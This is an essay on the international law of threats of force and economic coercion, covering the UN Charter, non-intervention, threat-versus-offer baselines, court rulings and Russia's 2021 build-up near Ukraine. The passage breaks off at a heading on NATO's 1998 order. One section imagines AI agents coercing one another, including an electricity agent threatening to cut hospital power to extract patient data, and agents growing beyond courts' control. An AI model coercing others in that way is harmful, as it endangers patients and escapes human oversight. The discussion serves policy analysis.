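# The law on threats of force and economic coercion between states, and what it offers as a precedent for powerful AI agents

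## The legal rules and why they are compared with rules for AI agents

International law forbids a state to threaten another state with armed force. It is far less strict about economic threats. A government may usually cut off aid, raise a tariff or close its market to change another state's policy, unless a treaty forbids it. States and lawyers have disputed since 1945 where such pressure becomes unlawful, if it ever does. These rules and disagreements could also serve as a model for deciding what powerful AI agents (software systems that act on behalf of a person or organisation) may do to one another when they bargain.

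### Article 2(4) and the Charter

The central text is Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty. It bars member states, in their dealings with other countries, from "the threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the organisation's purposes. The first of those purposes is to keep international peace and security. A threat breaks the rule even if no attack follows. "Force" here means armed force only, a reading that Roscini (2007), in *Threats of Armed Force and Contemporary International Law*, treats as well established.

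The ban on threats was new. In a 1907 Hague convention, states had agreed not to open hostilities without an explicit warning, which could be an ultimatum, so a threat of war was part of the correct procedure for starting one. The 1928 Pact of Paris outlawed war as an instrument of national policy but did not mention threats, although the jurist Ian Brownlie later suggested that it covered them by implication. Today, as Roscini notes, even an ultimatum that follows the 1907 convention is unlawful unless it complies with the modern rules on force.

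Those rules allow force in two situations. Under Article 51 a state keeps its right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". It must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The other situation is action by the Council itself, which has fifteen member states. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures without armed force, such as interrupting trade or communications (Article 41), or take military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). All UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block such a decision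 by voting against it.

A threat of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter differs from a "threat to the peace" under Article 39. In December 1963 Turkey threatened to invade Cyprus if the rights of Turkish Cypriots were not safeguarded, and it sent warships and aircraft to the waters off the north of the island. According to Roscini, the Security Council described the situation in March 1964 only as likely to threaten international peace. It found an actual threat to the peace in 1974, when Turkey invaded. The Council can also act when nobody has broken a rule. Its silence about a threat therefore proves little about whether the threat was lawful.

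### Non-intervention and where it comes from

The main limit on pressure between states short of armed force is the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to interfere coercively in matters that another state may decide freely. No article of the Charter expressly imposes this duty on states, and Article 2(7) restrains only the organisation itself. The rule is part of customary international law, which is unwritten. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice and also believe that the law requires or permits it. The belief matters because governments do many things regularly out of courtesy. For example, they greet visiting presidents with a guard of honour but do not believe that the law requires it.

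*On Coercion in International Law* (Helal, 2019) traces the modern rule to Latin American governments, which had long experienced intervention by the United States. They wrote it into a convention on the rights and duties of states in 1933 and into the Charter of the Organization of American States in 1948. Decolonisation then spread it to the rest of the world.

A state's reserved domain (*domaine réservé*) is what it may decide freely. Some scholars think it consists of rights that belong to every state by nature, such as the right to choose a constitution. Helal prefers to define it as whatever no international obligation governs. On this view, its size differs from state to state. Poland accepted obligations that extend to its domestic government when it joined the European Union, so the European Commission was not intruding on a matter that Poland could settle alone when it took disciplinary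 action in 2017 over the independence of Polish judges. North Korea has left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Security Council resolutions still oblige it to dismantle its nuclear programme. Other states may demand that it do so, but they may not back the demand with an unlawful threat of force, because Article 2(4) applies whatever the demand is about.

Interference in the reserved domain breaks the rule only if it is coercive. A foreign minister who criticises another country's election law interferes in a matter that country may decide for itself, but breaks no law because the criticism is not coercive. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, but it did not define the word.

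Governments that want a broad rule often rely on resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly can discuss and recommend, but it cannot legislate on such questions. Its resolutions may still be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The most important here is the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, adopted without a vote. Under the declaration, no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. Helal regards the declaration as an authoritative reading of the Charter and an expression of custom, though not binding in itself, and the Court took a similar view in 2005. The lawyer Oscar Schachter advised against treating such declarations as authoritative statements of law. His caution seems right, at least for the economic part, because custom depends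 on what states do as well as what they say. The United States let the declaration pass but imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in the 1980s.

### A court that needs consent

A state that suffers a clear breach of international law may have no court that can hear its case, or may win a judgment that nobody enforces. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but the Court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. They can do so through an agreement for the particular case, a clause in an earlier treaty or a standing declaration that accepts the Court's authority. A state that loses must comply with the judgment under Article 94 of the UN Charter. If it does not, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary" and where a permanent member can use its veto.

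States therefore respond to many wrongs themselves, and lawyers divide these responses into two kinds. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The standard example is ending voluntary aid, as the United States did when it stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua in the 1980s. A countermeasure would ordinarily be illegal, but the law excuses it if it responds to an earlier breach by the other state and meets certain conditions, including that it is proportionate and involves no armed force. Suppose two countries have agreed by treaty to let each other's airlines land, and one shuts out the other's planes without justification. The second may then suspend the first's landing rights until the first complies with the treaty again.

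The same act can be retorsion or a breach, depending on what the state has promised. A higher tariff is retorsion if the state never promised to keep its tariffs down. If it did promise, the increase is a breach, and the state needs an excuse for it.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most accounts of coercion start from the difference between a threat and an offer. A threat is a proposal to leave the other party worse off if it refuses, and an offer is a proposal to leave it better off if it agrees. "Worse off" and "better off" are relative to some other situation, called the baseline. The term comes from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose usual baseline was the "normal and expected course of events", as quoted in *Coercive Wage Offers*. In an example from *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the owner of a rare book asks a very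 high price from a buyer who longs for it. Most people would not call this demand coercive, even though the owner is in a sense threatening to keep the book, because a buyer who walks away is no worse off than before.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on whether it is compared with what normally happens or with what ought to happen. In *Coercion*, Kiener retells Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, but critics objected that this makes too much depend on the recipient's preferences. The objection is serious between governments, because a government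 under pressure has a strong reason to prefer the baseline that makes the proposal a threat.

Foreign aid shows how states come to disagree about what counts as coercion. Suppose a rich country has paid for its neighbour's hospitals for twenty years and now says it will stop unless the neighbour changes its foreign policy. The neighbour stands to lose money it expected, but the donor never owed that money and sees itself as attaching a condition to a gift. Helal in effect uses legal duty as the baseline. On this view, withholding help is not in itself coercion, because nothing in international law entitles weak states to help from powerful ones. But the United States is bound by treaty to defend South Korea and Japan. If it made that defence conditional on larger military budgets in both countries, it would be withholding something it owes, and Helal would count this as unlawful coercion.

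Western governments, which used embargoes and aid as tools of diplomacy, had good reason to defend such a baseline. Many newly independent states rejected the starting position as unfair because colonial rule had helped produce it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge makes a more general version of this complaint, which Scott Anderson summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion*. In Pogge's view, rich countries built the rules of the world economy partly through conquest and superior strength, so a bargain that looks voluntary under those rules may rest on older coercion. Legal duty is the easier baseline to apply, because a lawyer can look up what a state has promised, but it takes as given the existing distribution of wealth and power, which the poorer states were contesting.

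### The question about AI agents

An AI agent might run a region's electricity supply for the company that owns it, while a second agent manages the region's hospitals for a public authority. Suppose the company wants the hospitals' patient data. To get it, the first agent could offer cheaper power, refuse to renew the supply contract when it runs out, or threaten to cut the power tonight. If agents acting for different people come to control what others depend on, which of these kinds of pressure should the rules forbid?

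Forbidding all of them would end bargaining, since negotiators must be free to walk away, but forbidding only physical attack would leave the hospitals exposed. The refusal to renew is the hard case, and it raises the problem of the baseline again, more sharply if the first agent has also driven every other supplier out of the region. Kiener reports the philosopher David Zimmerman's argument that even an offer can be coercive when the person making it is actively keeping the other from something better.

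Domestic law already has rules for such cases. Courts set aside contracts that a party signed under duress, meaning wrongful pressure that left it no real choice, and they punish blackmail and extortion. Anderson points out in *Coercion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people ask questions about coercion almost exclusively where a working legal authority can already enforce rules against both sides. Merchants and customers exchange goods because the law prevents them from taking what they want. Without such an authority, judgments about coercion lose their basis. Thomas Hobbes thought that whoever performs first under an agreement then has no assurance that the other party will perform. Immanuel Kant, whom the entry also discusses, did not think that life without a state must be a war of all against all, but he held that rights remain provisional where no competent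 judge can settle disputes over them.

States mostly have no reliable judge above them. They are also far more powerful than private litigants, and each knows less about what the others intend. AI agents might come to share some of this if they controlled so much that courts and regulators could not easily overrule them. The law of duress would then lack the authority it depends on, and the law between states would be the closer model, because governments made it for parties in that position. The model is imperfect, and Anderson doubts that one can say much that is useful about international coercion in general. Powerful states often break Article 2(4), so it is weak evidence that powerful agents would keep a similar rule. It also binds only states, so anyone who wants such a rule for AI agents would have to write one and give someone the power to enforce it.

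A simpler course would be to make sure that courts can always overrule the agents. If that succeeds, domestic law will cover most cases and the comparison with states will matter little. The comparison is hypothetical for present AI systems, because courts can give orders to the people and companies that operate them. If one company's agent pressed another's into a bad contract today, an ordinary court would decide the dispute under contract law.

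## What counts as a threat of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force but does not define them, and the records of the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments agreed the text, do not explain the word. The drafters were concerned with a loophole in the rules of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League had restricted "war", and governments had avoided the restriction by not calling their military operations a war. Sturchler, in *The Threat of Force in International Law*, describes the phrase "threat or use of force" as the drafters' way of closing that loophole.

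In the following decades lawyers and governments argued at length about "force" and very little about "threat". Sturchler gives the Cold War as one reason. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on threats to deter the other, so neither had much interest in examining the ban closely. The neglect also prolonged itself, because lawyers usually work out which threats are unlawful by studying what governments condemn, and a government cannot convincingly condemn a threat if nobody knows which threats are unlawful.

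### Four definitions

Brownlie's 1963 definition, probably the one lawyers quote most often, describes a threat as a government's "express or implied promise" to resort to force unless another state accepts certain demands. In 1988 the lawyer Romana Sadurska defined it as a message, open or implied, that force will follow "if a rule or demand is not complied with". Her wording also covers a state that announces in advance how it will enforce a rule, as Sweden did in 1983 when it authorised its armed forces to fire on foreign submarines found submerged in its waters. Sadurska also put more weight on the effect on the target, counting a message as a threat only if it makes the target expect severe harm and leaves it no reasonable choice except to adapt.

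The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, addressed threats in its work on a code of international crimes. Its 1989 commentary defined a threat as an act intended to make a state believe that it would face force unless it met certain demands. The 1991 draft dropped the reference to demands and covered declarations, communications, "demonstrations of force or any other measures" that would give a government good reason to believe that another state was seriously contemplating aggression against it. Aggression is the gravest form of unlawful force, so a threat to fire on a single patrol boat might have fallen outside the draft.

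In 1995 the Commission dropped the provision, after the member in charge of the draft proposed leaving it out because the crime was too "vague and imprecise". The code it completed in 1996 does not mention threats of aggression. This was reasonable for a criminal code, since a court needs a precise definition before it can send someone to prison. The decision did not change Article 2(4), which binds states, and scholars still use the 1991 wording as a starting point.

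In 2007, Roscini defined a threat as an open or implied promise to use armed force unlawfully against another state, where the threatener can choose whether to carry it out.

| Definition | Is a demand necessary? | What is threatened? | What else must be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlie (1963) | Yes | Force | A government makes the promise |
| Sadurska (1988) | Yes, or a rule to obey | Force | The message leaves the target little choice |
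| Commission (1991) | No | Aggression | The target has good reason to believe it |
| Roscini (2007) | No | Unlawful armed force | Carrying it out depends on the threatener |

### A threat that asks for nothing

Brownlie's definition fits ultimatums. In 2023, for example, the West African regional organisation ECOWAS gave the officers who had seized power in Niger a deadline to release and reinstate the president, Mohamed Bazoum. Most threats between states have this form, with harm as the alternative to giving in.

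Scholars disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers threats that don't seek anything from the target. Roscini gives the example of a delirious dictator who vows to annihilate another country and asks for nothing. He sees no reason to exempt such a vow from the ban merely because the target can do nothing to avert it. The legal scholars Yoram Dinstein, Nigel White and Robert Cryer agree. But Albrecht Randelzhofer argues in his commentary on the Charter that Article 2(4) covers only threats that aim at a specific reaction from the target.

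The disagreement is ultimately about what the ban is for. If it protects a government's freedom to decide, a threat must include a demand, because without one there is no decision to distort. If it also protects countries from living in fear of attack, the dictator's vow is at least as bad as an ultimatum. The text of Article 2(4) favours Roscini's view, because it does not mention demands and links the ban to the purposes of the UN, the first of which is peace and security. His view also makes the legal notion of a threat wider than the philosophical one, which requires a proposal that the other party can accept or refuse.

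A practical objection to his view is that a threat that refers to no dispute usually appears meaningless. Sturchler therefore argues that a threat needs a "peg of dispute". Janković and co-authors go further in a recent article that develops a test for implicit threats, arguing that a threat is credible only if there is a dispute and a related demand. On this reasoning, Iranian calls to destroy Israel do not qualify. Yet when President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called in 2005 for Israel to be "wiped off the map", the United States, Russia and several other governments condemned him. His words don't clearly support either side, because a call for a country to disappear is not necessarily a promise that the speaker's own army will attack it.

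Janković's position is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same article, which argues that a threat remains unlawful even if the target ignores it, because Article 2(4) is meant to prevent the act of threatening as well as its effect on decisions. That reason applies equally to the dictator's vow. A better rule would treat the absence of a demand as evidence that the speaker may not be serious, but would still count the vow as a threat if other facts, such as missiles being moved into range, showed that he was serious.

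### Deterring and compelling

When a state does attach a demand to a threat, Roscini calls the threat deterrent if the state wants the target to refrain from something, such as joining an alliance. The threat is compellent if the state wants the target to do something, such as give up a province or change its constitution. In *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, Reichberg and Syse (2018) use the same distinction, which they take from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

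Deterrent threats are said to succeed more often than compellent ones, but their success may be overstated. If a neighbour never intended to join an alliance, a threat meant to keep it out will appear to have worked. Compliance with a compellent threat is easier to observe because the target has to do something visible, which may also make complying humiliating.

A deterrent threat can be unlawful, even though "deterrent" sounds defensive. One of Roscini's examples is a threat that aims to stop a country from resisting an invasion. The invader is deterring the defenders, but its threat is plainly unlawful. A threat's lawfulness depends on whether the threatened force would itself be lawful, and the same test applies to nuclear deterrence.

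### A message that reaches its target

A threat can work only if the target knows about it, whereas governments usually try to keep plans for an attack secret. If an army secretly rehearses an invasion and the neighbour never finds out, Roscini would call this possible preparation for aggression, but not a threat.

The form of the message matters less. The Commission's examples ranged from public declarations and diplomatic notes to massing troops near a border. Roscini adds legislation, if it is precise enough about the target and content of the threat. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or the chances of peaceful reunification are exhausted. A 2002 American law, nicknamed the Hague Invasion Act by critics, allows the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free US personnel held by the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

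Vague statements are harder to classify. In 1991 and 1992 British and American officials made statements about Libya that did not rule out force. Brownlie, representing Libya before the International Court of Justice, argued that saying force may be used "if it proves necessary" is itself a threat. Britain replied that ambiguous public remarks could not prove so serious an accusation, and the United States said that it had not decided on any option. The Court did not settle the point. Roscini thinks that phrases such as "we have not ruled out anything" can amount to a threat if officials repeat them consistently. This seems right, although a rule that treated every such phrase as a threat would leave foreign ministers unable to answer a journalist's question about military plans.

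### Who controls the harm

Suppose one country learns that a second is about to attack a third, and it tells the third. In Roscini's terms this is a warning rather than a threat, because the first country can neither order the attack nor call it off. The news may still cause as much fear as a threat would.

It is harder to tell a warning from a threat if the state passing on news of an attack also supplies the attacker with weapons. The supplier may not command the attacking army, but it could make the attack much harder by stopping deliveries. The lawyer Francis Grimal has argued that a state can make a threat indirectly, by equipping another state to threaten a third. Whether the supplier is responsible for the threat then depends on how closely it controls or supports the force that would attack.

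### Intent

A naval exercise off a neighbour's coast can be routine training, a way of frightening the neighbour into a concession, or the last stage before an invasion. Roscini distinguishes these by the state's intention. A state that has decided to attack has *animus aggressionis*, the intention to commit aggression, while one that only wants to put pressure on its neighbour has *animus minandi*, the intention to threaten. If the state has no hostile intention, the exercise is lawful.

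On this account, a state can make a threat it doesn't mean to carry out, and such a bluff is unlawful if its purpose is to frighten. The categories can also overlap. Japan threatened French Indochina in 1940 and 1941 partly to secure a base for later attacks on the Philippines and Malaya.

Intention is difficult to prove, so Roscini relies on the circumstances. In March 1987, during a crisis in the Aegean Sea, the Greek prime minister said that his armed forces could "teach the Turks a very hard lesson" if Turkey continued its aggressive acts. At a calmer time, this might have passed as bluster. Past behaviour matters too. When Iraq moved tanks and artillery within range of Kuwait in 1994, Britain and New Zealand called the deployment a threat, pointing out that Iraq had invaded Kuwait four years earlier and still refused to recognise its borders.

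Under this method, a country with a record of aggression may find that others read its ordinary military exercises as threats, while a country with a clean record has more room to intimidate. The record is still relevant evidence, but it should carry less weight than the details of the deployment.

### Credibility, gravity and imminence

The Commission's 1991 draft made credibility depend on whether the target had "good reason" to believe that the other state was contemplating an attack. The Commission explained that an impartial third party must be able to verify that reason from objective facts. Otherwise, an anxious government could turn any military exercise into a violation by claiming to be afraid. Conversely, a government may play down a real threat to avoid a panic or a run on its currency.

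A threat is more credible from a neighbour with a large army and a history of carrying out its threats than from a distant state without ships, though a military superpower can be credible at any distance. Jankovic and Roeben (2024), in *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine*, argue that less credible threats should not automatically fall outside Article 2(4). Their caution makes sense, because if the article covered only threats that were very likely to be carried out, a state could intimidate others freely as long as it left some doubt about whether it would act.

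The law is less developed on gravity, meaning how serious the threatened force must be. Swaine (2025), in *Prohibiting Threats of Aggression*, points out that the law on the use of force now distinguishes graver wrongs such as aggression, but the rules on threats do not. The same rule therefore covers a threat to invade and a threat to chase away a fishing patrol. Janković proposes applying the existing thresholds for force to threats. A threat of aggression or of an armed attack would always be grave enough, and lawyers would judge threats of lesser force case by case.

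It is hard to say whether less serious acts, such as incursions into another country's airspace, count as threats of force. A single unannounced military flight can signal that more will follow. But in 2022 Greece and Turkey accused each other of more than a thousand airspace violations, and incursions that happen constantly without consequences may stop frightening anyone.

Lawyers disagree most openly about whether a threat must be imminent. Roscini does not require imminence. White and Cryer call immediacy good evidence of a real threat but think requiring it would be too restrictive. Jankovic and Roeben find support for imminence in the French version of the Charter, which uses *menace*, a word they connect with the Latin for imminence. This etymology is a weak basis for a legal rule. The better argument is that a danger that may become real at some unknown point puts little pressure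 on a government today. Janković's article accordingly excludes latent risks but does not require a date.

China's 2005 law shows why a threat should not need a date to count as one. The law sets no deadline, yet it may influence what Taiwanese politicians say about independence this year. If imminence means only that the threat must be able to affect present decisions, the two positions differ little. If it means that the force must be close in time, the requirement would exclude some of the most effective threats.

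### What courts and arbitrators have decided

The International Court of Justice has twice considered whether warships or manoeuvres amounted to a threat, and both times it found no violation on that ground. The first case arose in the Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, where an Albanian shore battery had fired at British ships. On 22 October 1946 Britain sent four warships through the strait with crews at action stations, and two struck mines.

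Albania argued that the passage had violated its sovereignty. In its 1949 judgment, as Roscini reads it, the Court did not regard the passage as "a demonstration of force for the purpose of exercising political pressure". It found Britain's conduct of the operation reasonable after the earlier firing. The judgment may also reflect the circumstances just after the Second World War, when the events took place. It would be rash to treat it as general permission for battle-ready warships to pass close to a hostile coast.

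Nicaragua brought the second case in the 1980s, when the United States was supporting an armed rebellion against its government. American forces repeatedly held military exercises near Nicaragua's borders, some jointly with Honduras. Nicaragua told the Court that US officials had described the exercises as a programme of "perception management". It argued that the exercises were part of a sustained policy of force, intended to frighten its government into accepting American political demands.

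In 1986 the Court held that the manoeuvres did not breach the ban "in the circumstances in which they were held". It did not explain which circumstances were decisive. This is unsatisfying because Nicaragua had pointed to a message, a target and a demand, and a reader cannot tell which of them the Court thought was missing. The finding covered only the manoeuvres. The Court considered the arming of the rebels separately and condemned it.

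An arbitral tribunal reached a different result in *Guyana v. Suriname* in 2007. The two countries disagreed about their maritime boundary. In June 2000 a Canadian oil company licensed by Guyana was preparing to drill in the disputed waters when Surinamese navy vessels approached its rig. The navy ordered the crew to leave within twelve hours and said that otherwise "the consequences will be yours".

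Suriname described this as law enforcement in its own waters. The tribunal found that it was a threat of military action, contrary to the UN Charter, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and general international law. It refused Guyana's claim for compensation.

The order did not mention weapons and went to a private company, yet the tribunal readily found a threat against Guyana. The navy had given a clear instruction and a deadline, and everyone could see the ships that would enforce it. Nicaragua had asked the Court to infer a similar message from months of exercises. The two decisions suggest that a small force that gives an explicit order is easier to condemn than a large one that states no demand, even if the large one causes more fear.

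### Why military strength alone is not a threat

A powerful state does not break Article 2(4) by having a large army or letting others know about it, even if a small neighbour feels threatened all the time. In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that international law does not limit a state's level of armaments, except where the state has accepted a limit. The Pacific island state of Nauru made a similar point in 1995, during the proceedings on nuclear weapons, when it told the Court that not every disparity of power is a threat "actionable at law".

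Military strength alone is not a threat of force, mainly because a state does not send a message to anyone in particular just by being strong. It may keep a large army to defend itself, reassure allies or satisfy domestic politics. If strength were enough, powerful states would be in permanent breach and could comply only by disarming. States that want limits on weapons negotiate treaties for that purpose.

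For similar reasons, higher military budgets, arms purchases and long-established bases are normally lawful. Poland, for example, sharply increased its defence spending after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but evidently for defence. Military parades also usually fall outside the ban, because they convey a general impression of power to audiences at home and abroad.

Rearmament can still contribute to a threat when other evidence shows an aggressive purpose. Germany rearmed in the 1930s in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and then used its army to extract territory. After the war a US military tribunal in Nuremberg said that a nation may make itself militarily strong "as long as there is no aggressive intent". That standard is easy to apply after an attack, when the archives are open, but less useful to a government watching its neighbour rearm.

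### Threats made without words

China's actions in the Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996 show how a state can pressure a population without issuing an ultimatum. In July and August 1995, China tested missiles about 85 miles north of Taiwan. In November, shortly before Taiwan's legislative elections, Chinese forces rehearsed a landing on Taiwan. In March 1996, a few days before the island's first direct presidential election, China resumed the missile tests and held live-fire exercises near Taiwan's two largest ports.

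China did not invade Taiwan, but Roscini reports that the stock market and the currency fell abruptly, people withdrew their savings and stockpiled food, and the exercises scared off 30% of foreign tourists and investors. The timing suggests that China wanted to influence how people voted. It is unclear whether Article 2(4) protected Taiwan, because it refers to threats against states and governments disagree about whether Taiwan is one.

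Janković's test is meant to identify such threats more reliably. It starts from the idea that using force is an action, while threatening force is communication. An implicit threat is a military message that the recipient has to infer from conduct or context. Words can also convey an implicit threat. In 1962 Pakistan complained to the Security Council about an Indian government pamphlet on Kashmir, which said that India was patient but there was "a limit to patience and tolerance".

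The test has five elements. A state must direct a military message at an identifiable target in order to influence its decisions. The message must refer to a future use of force that is credible, grave enough and imminent, which here means only that it is more than a latent risk. The target must also perceive the message as a threat, although an impartial observer's assessment can correct for a government that overreacts to a message or ignores a real threat.

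The main difficulty is deciding whether a troop movement is aimed at a particular state. Jankovic and Roeben adopt indicators drawn up by an international mission that investigated the 2008 war in Georgia. On these indicators, military activity shows hostile intent when it is "non-routine, suspiciously timed, scaled up, intensified, geographically proximate", resembles the start of an actual battle, and is easy to connect with a foreign policy message. States conducting routine exercises, by contrast, announce major manoeuvres in advance and invite foreign observers under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures. If a state suddenly stops doing so, its neighbours have reason to suspect that the exercise is aimed at them.

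### Russia's build-up near Ukraine

In late 2021 Russia gathered a large force near Ukraine and denied that it planned to invade. Its UN representative argued that where a country places troops on its own territory is a domestic matter, and China supported him. That is close to the law on military strength in general, but the build-up could still count as a threat of force if it had become a message to Ukraine.

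The military facts strongly support that view. Estimates of the force ranged from 100,000 to 190,000 soldiers, some of them in Crimea and others in Belarus, within reach of Kyiv. NATO's secretary general said the troops had medical units, command posts and logistics, which an army needs for a campaign. Ukraine's UN ambassador listed missile units, air-defence systems and landing ships. Jankovic and Roeben add that Russia did not follow the transparency measures for large exercises.

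The dispute is easy to identify as well. Russia objected to growing Western influence in the former Soviet republics and to NATO's expansion, and President Vladimir Putin had made statements implying that he might use force if his demands were not met. His government had the means to do so and had intervened in Georgia in 2008 and in Crimea in 2014. An attack on the scale that the deployment made possible would clearly be grave enough, and the field hospitals suggested that it would come soon.

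The last element, Ukraine's own perception, is much less clear. The head of its military intelligence warned of an attack by late January. But President Volodymyr Zelensky urged people not to panic and asked anyone with firm information about an invasion to share it. When the United States began to withdraw the families of its diplomats, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the decision premature. Zelensky's public statements don't show whether he doubted that Russia would attack or wanted to protect the economy from a panic.

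Foreign governments were divided too. American and British ministers warned repeatedly that Russia could invade at any moment. Turkey's president called an invasion unrealistic, and France's president passed on Putin's assurance that there would be no escalation. Jankovic and Roeben admit that such statements often follow political interests and that conflicting statements have limited value. They give more weight to what governments did, because even fairly neutral countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia eventually told their citizens to leave Ukraine.

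They conclude that Russia's build-up was a credible threat despite the denials. This conflicts with how Roscini's article treats an earlier case. In 1971 Guinea complained that Portugal was threatening to attack it. Roscini classifies Portugal's conduct as preparation for aggression rather than a threat, because Portuguese officials denied preparing an invasion. By that reasoning, Russia's denials would put its build-up outside the ban on threats, however frightening it was.

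That result would be hard to defend, because a government can deny its plans in public while positioning its troops so that everyone sees them, and the denial helps it escape responsibility for the pressure. The better view is that conduct counts as a threat despite a denial when it is visible and specific enough to outweigh the words. On the facts known by early February 2022, Russia's build-up met that standard, even though Ukraine's leaders hesitated to say so.

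This judgment looks easier since the invasion on 24 February 2022 than it was at the time. In 1989 the Commission's drafting committee noted that only a judge looking back at the circumstances could determine whether there had been a threat of aggression. A government facing a build-up has to decide before any judge can, usually with intelligence that it cannot publish and that other governments may not believe.

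## When a threat of force is lawful

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked for a legal opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice (1996) answered with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but carries great weight with them. The opinion includes a general rule, covering any weapon, that if using force would be illegal in a given case, "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is illegal too. For example, a state may not threaten force to obtain another country's territory, or to make that country follow or give up a political or economic policy.

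### The rule as an inference

The rule works as a short argument:

1. If it would be illegal for a state to use certain force in certain circumstances, it is illegal to threaten that force.
2. The force that this state threatens would be illegal in the circumstances in which it says it would act.
3. The threat is therefore illegal.

The Court gave only brief support for the link between threat and use. It said that the two notions "stand together" in Article 2(4) and noted that no government had argued otherwise, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence. The drafting history also supports the link. According to Sturchler, the Charter's drafters meant "threat" and "force" to describe a single wrong. Roscini quotes an argument from principle that J. M. Yepes, a Colombian member of the International Law Commission, made in 1950. Yepes said that an aggressor who uses force at least runs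 a risk, so one who gets the same result by threats is acting in a more cowardly way.

A threat to use force illegally is itself illegal, but it does not follow that a threat to use force lawfully is always lawful. The Court wrote that a declared readiness to use force must conform to the Charter "if it is to be lawful", so conformity is necessary, but the Court left open whether it is enough. Yoram Dinstein treats it as enough and calls such a declaration a legitimate warning. He is surely right about the ordinary case. If a country may shoot at invaders, it would be perverse to forbid it to warn them beforehand, when the warning might deter them.

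It is often harder to decide whether the threatened force would be illegal, because nobody has used it yet. A lawyer has to imagine that the condition attached to the threat has been met and ask whether the response would then be lawful. This is easy if a government says exactly what it will do and when. If it says only that all options are open, there may be nothing definite to judge.

### Promising to fight back

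The simplest lawful threat is a promise to resist an invasion. Customary law requires any act of self-defence to be necessary and proportionate to the attack. A small island state may therefore warn a hostile neighbour that it will sink any landing craft, but not that it will burn the neighbour's cities. Allies may make the same promise to one another, and France told the Court that defensive alliances are lawful even though they imply a deterrent threat.

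Such promises are lawful because the force would come only after an attack. A government that says "stop your exercises or we will bomb your barracks" is threatening to strike first, and governments disagree about whether the law ever allows that. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building and threatened to make similar attacks if necessary. The General Assembly and the Security Council both condemned the threats. The Court's later rule supports the condemnations, since an unfinished reactor is not an armed attack. In 2006 Iran similarly complained to the UN about American, British and Israeli statements that did not rule out force against it.

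A state can also threaten force after an attack. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, sent a military force and threatened to remove the Argentine troops if they did not leave. Argentina complained that the exclusion zone Britain declared around the islands was an unlawful threat. Roscini considers Thatcher's threat lawful because Britain was responding to an armed attack.

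James Green and Francis Grimal have examined closely when a threat can itself be a lawful means of self-defence, according to *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force*, a literature review that Smith (2018) wrote for a lawyers' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The requirement of necessity counts in favour of such threats, because force is necessary only if milder means will not do, and a threat gives an occupier the chance to leave before anyone has to fight. In the Falklands the threat failed and Britain retook the islands by force. It would be strange if the law allowed Britain to do that but not to threaten it first.

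### Threats with the Security Council's permission

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops, ships and aircraft to the region, assembled a coalition and gave Iraq a deadline to withdraw. Roscini considers these threats lawful because other states had the right to help Kuwait defend itself. This right lasts only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. One could argue that the trade embargo the Council imposed within days of the invasion ended the right, although the embargo had not freed Kuwait. The Council removed this doubt in November by authorising force if Iraq was still in Kuwait after 15 January 1991.

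Haiti is a clearer test of the Council's role, because self-defence was not available. General Raoul Cédras's military government had overthrown the elected president but had not attacked another state. A demand that he step down was close to the Court's example of an illegal threat, since it concerned who should govern Haiti. On 31 July 1994 the Council authorised force in Resolution 940. After that, the United States could lawfully threaten to invade unless Cédras left, although the same threat a month earlier would have broken Article 2(4). In September he agreed to leave, when American aircraft were already on their way.

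In 2002 and 2003 governments disagreed about whether the Council had authorised force against Iraq. Roscini thinks the American and British threats before the invasion were lawful only if three resolutions, from 1990, 1991 and 2002, together authorised it. Britain's attorney general argued that they did. The Court's rule doesn't settle this kind of disagreement, because it makes the legality of a threat depend on the legality of the force threatened. Every dispute about when states may use force therefore extends to threats as well.

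### NATO's order of October 1998

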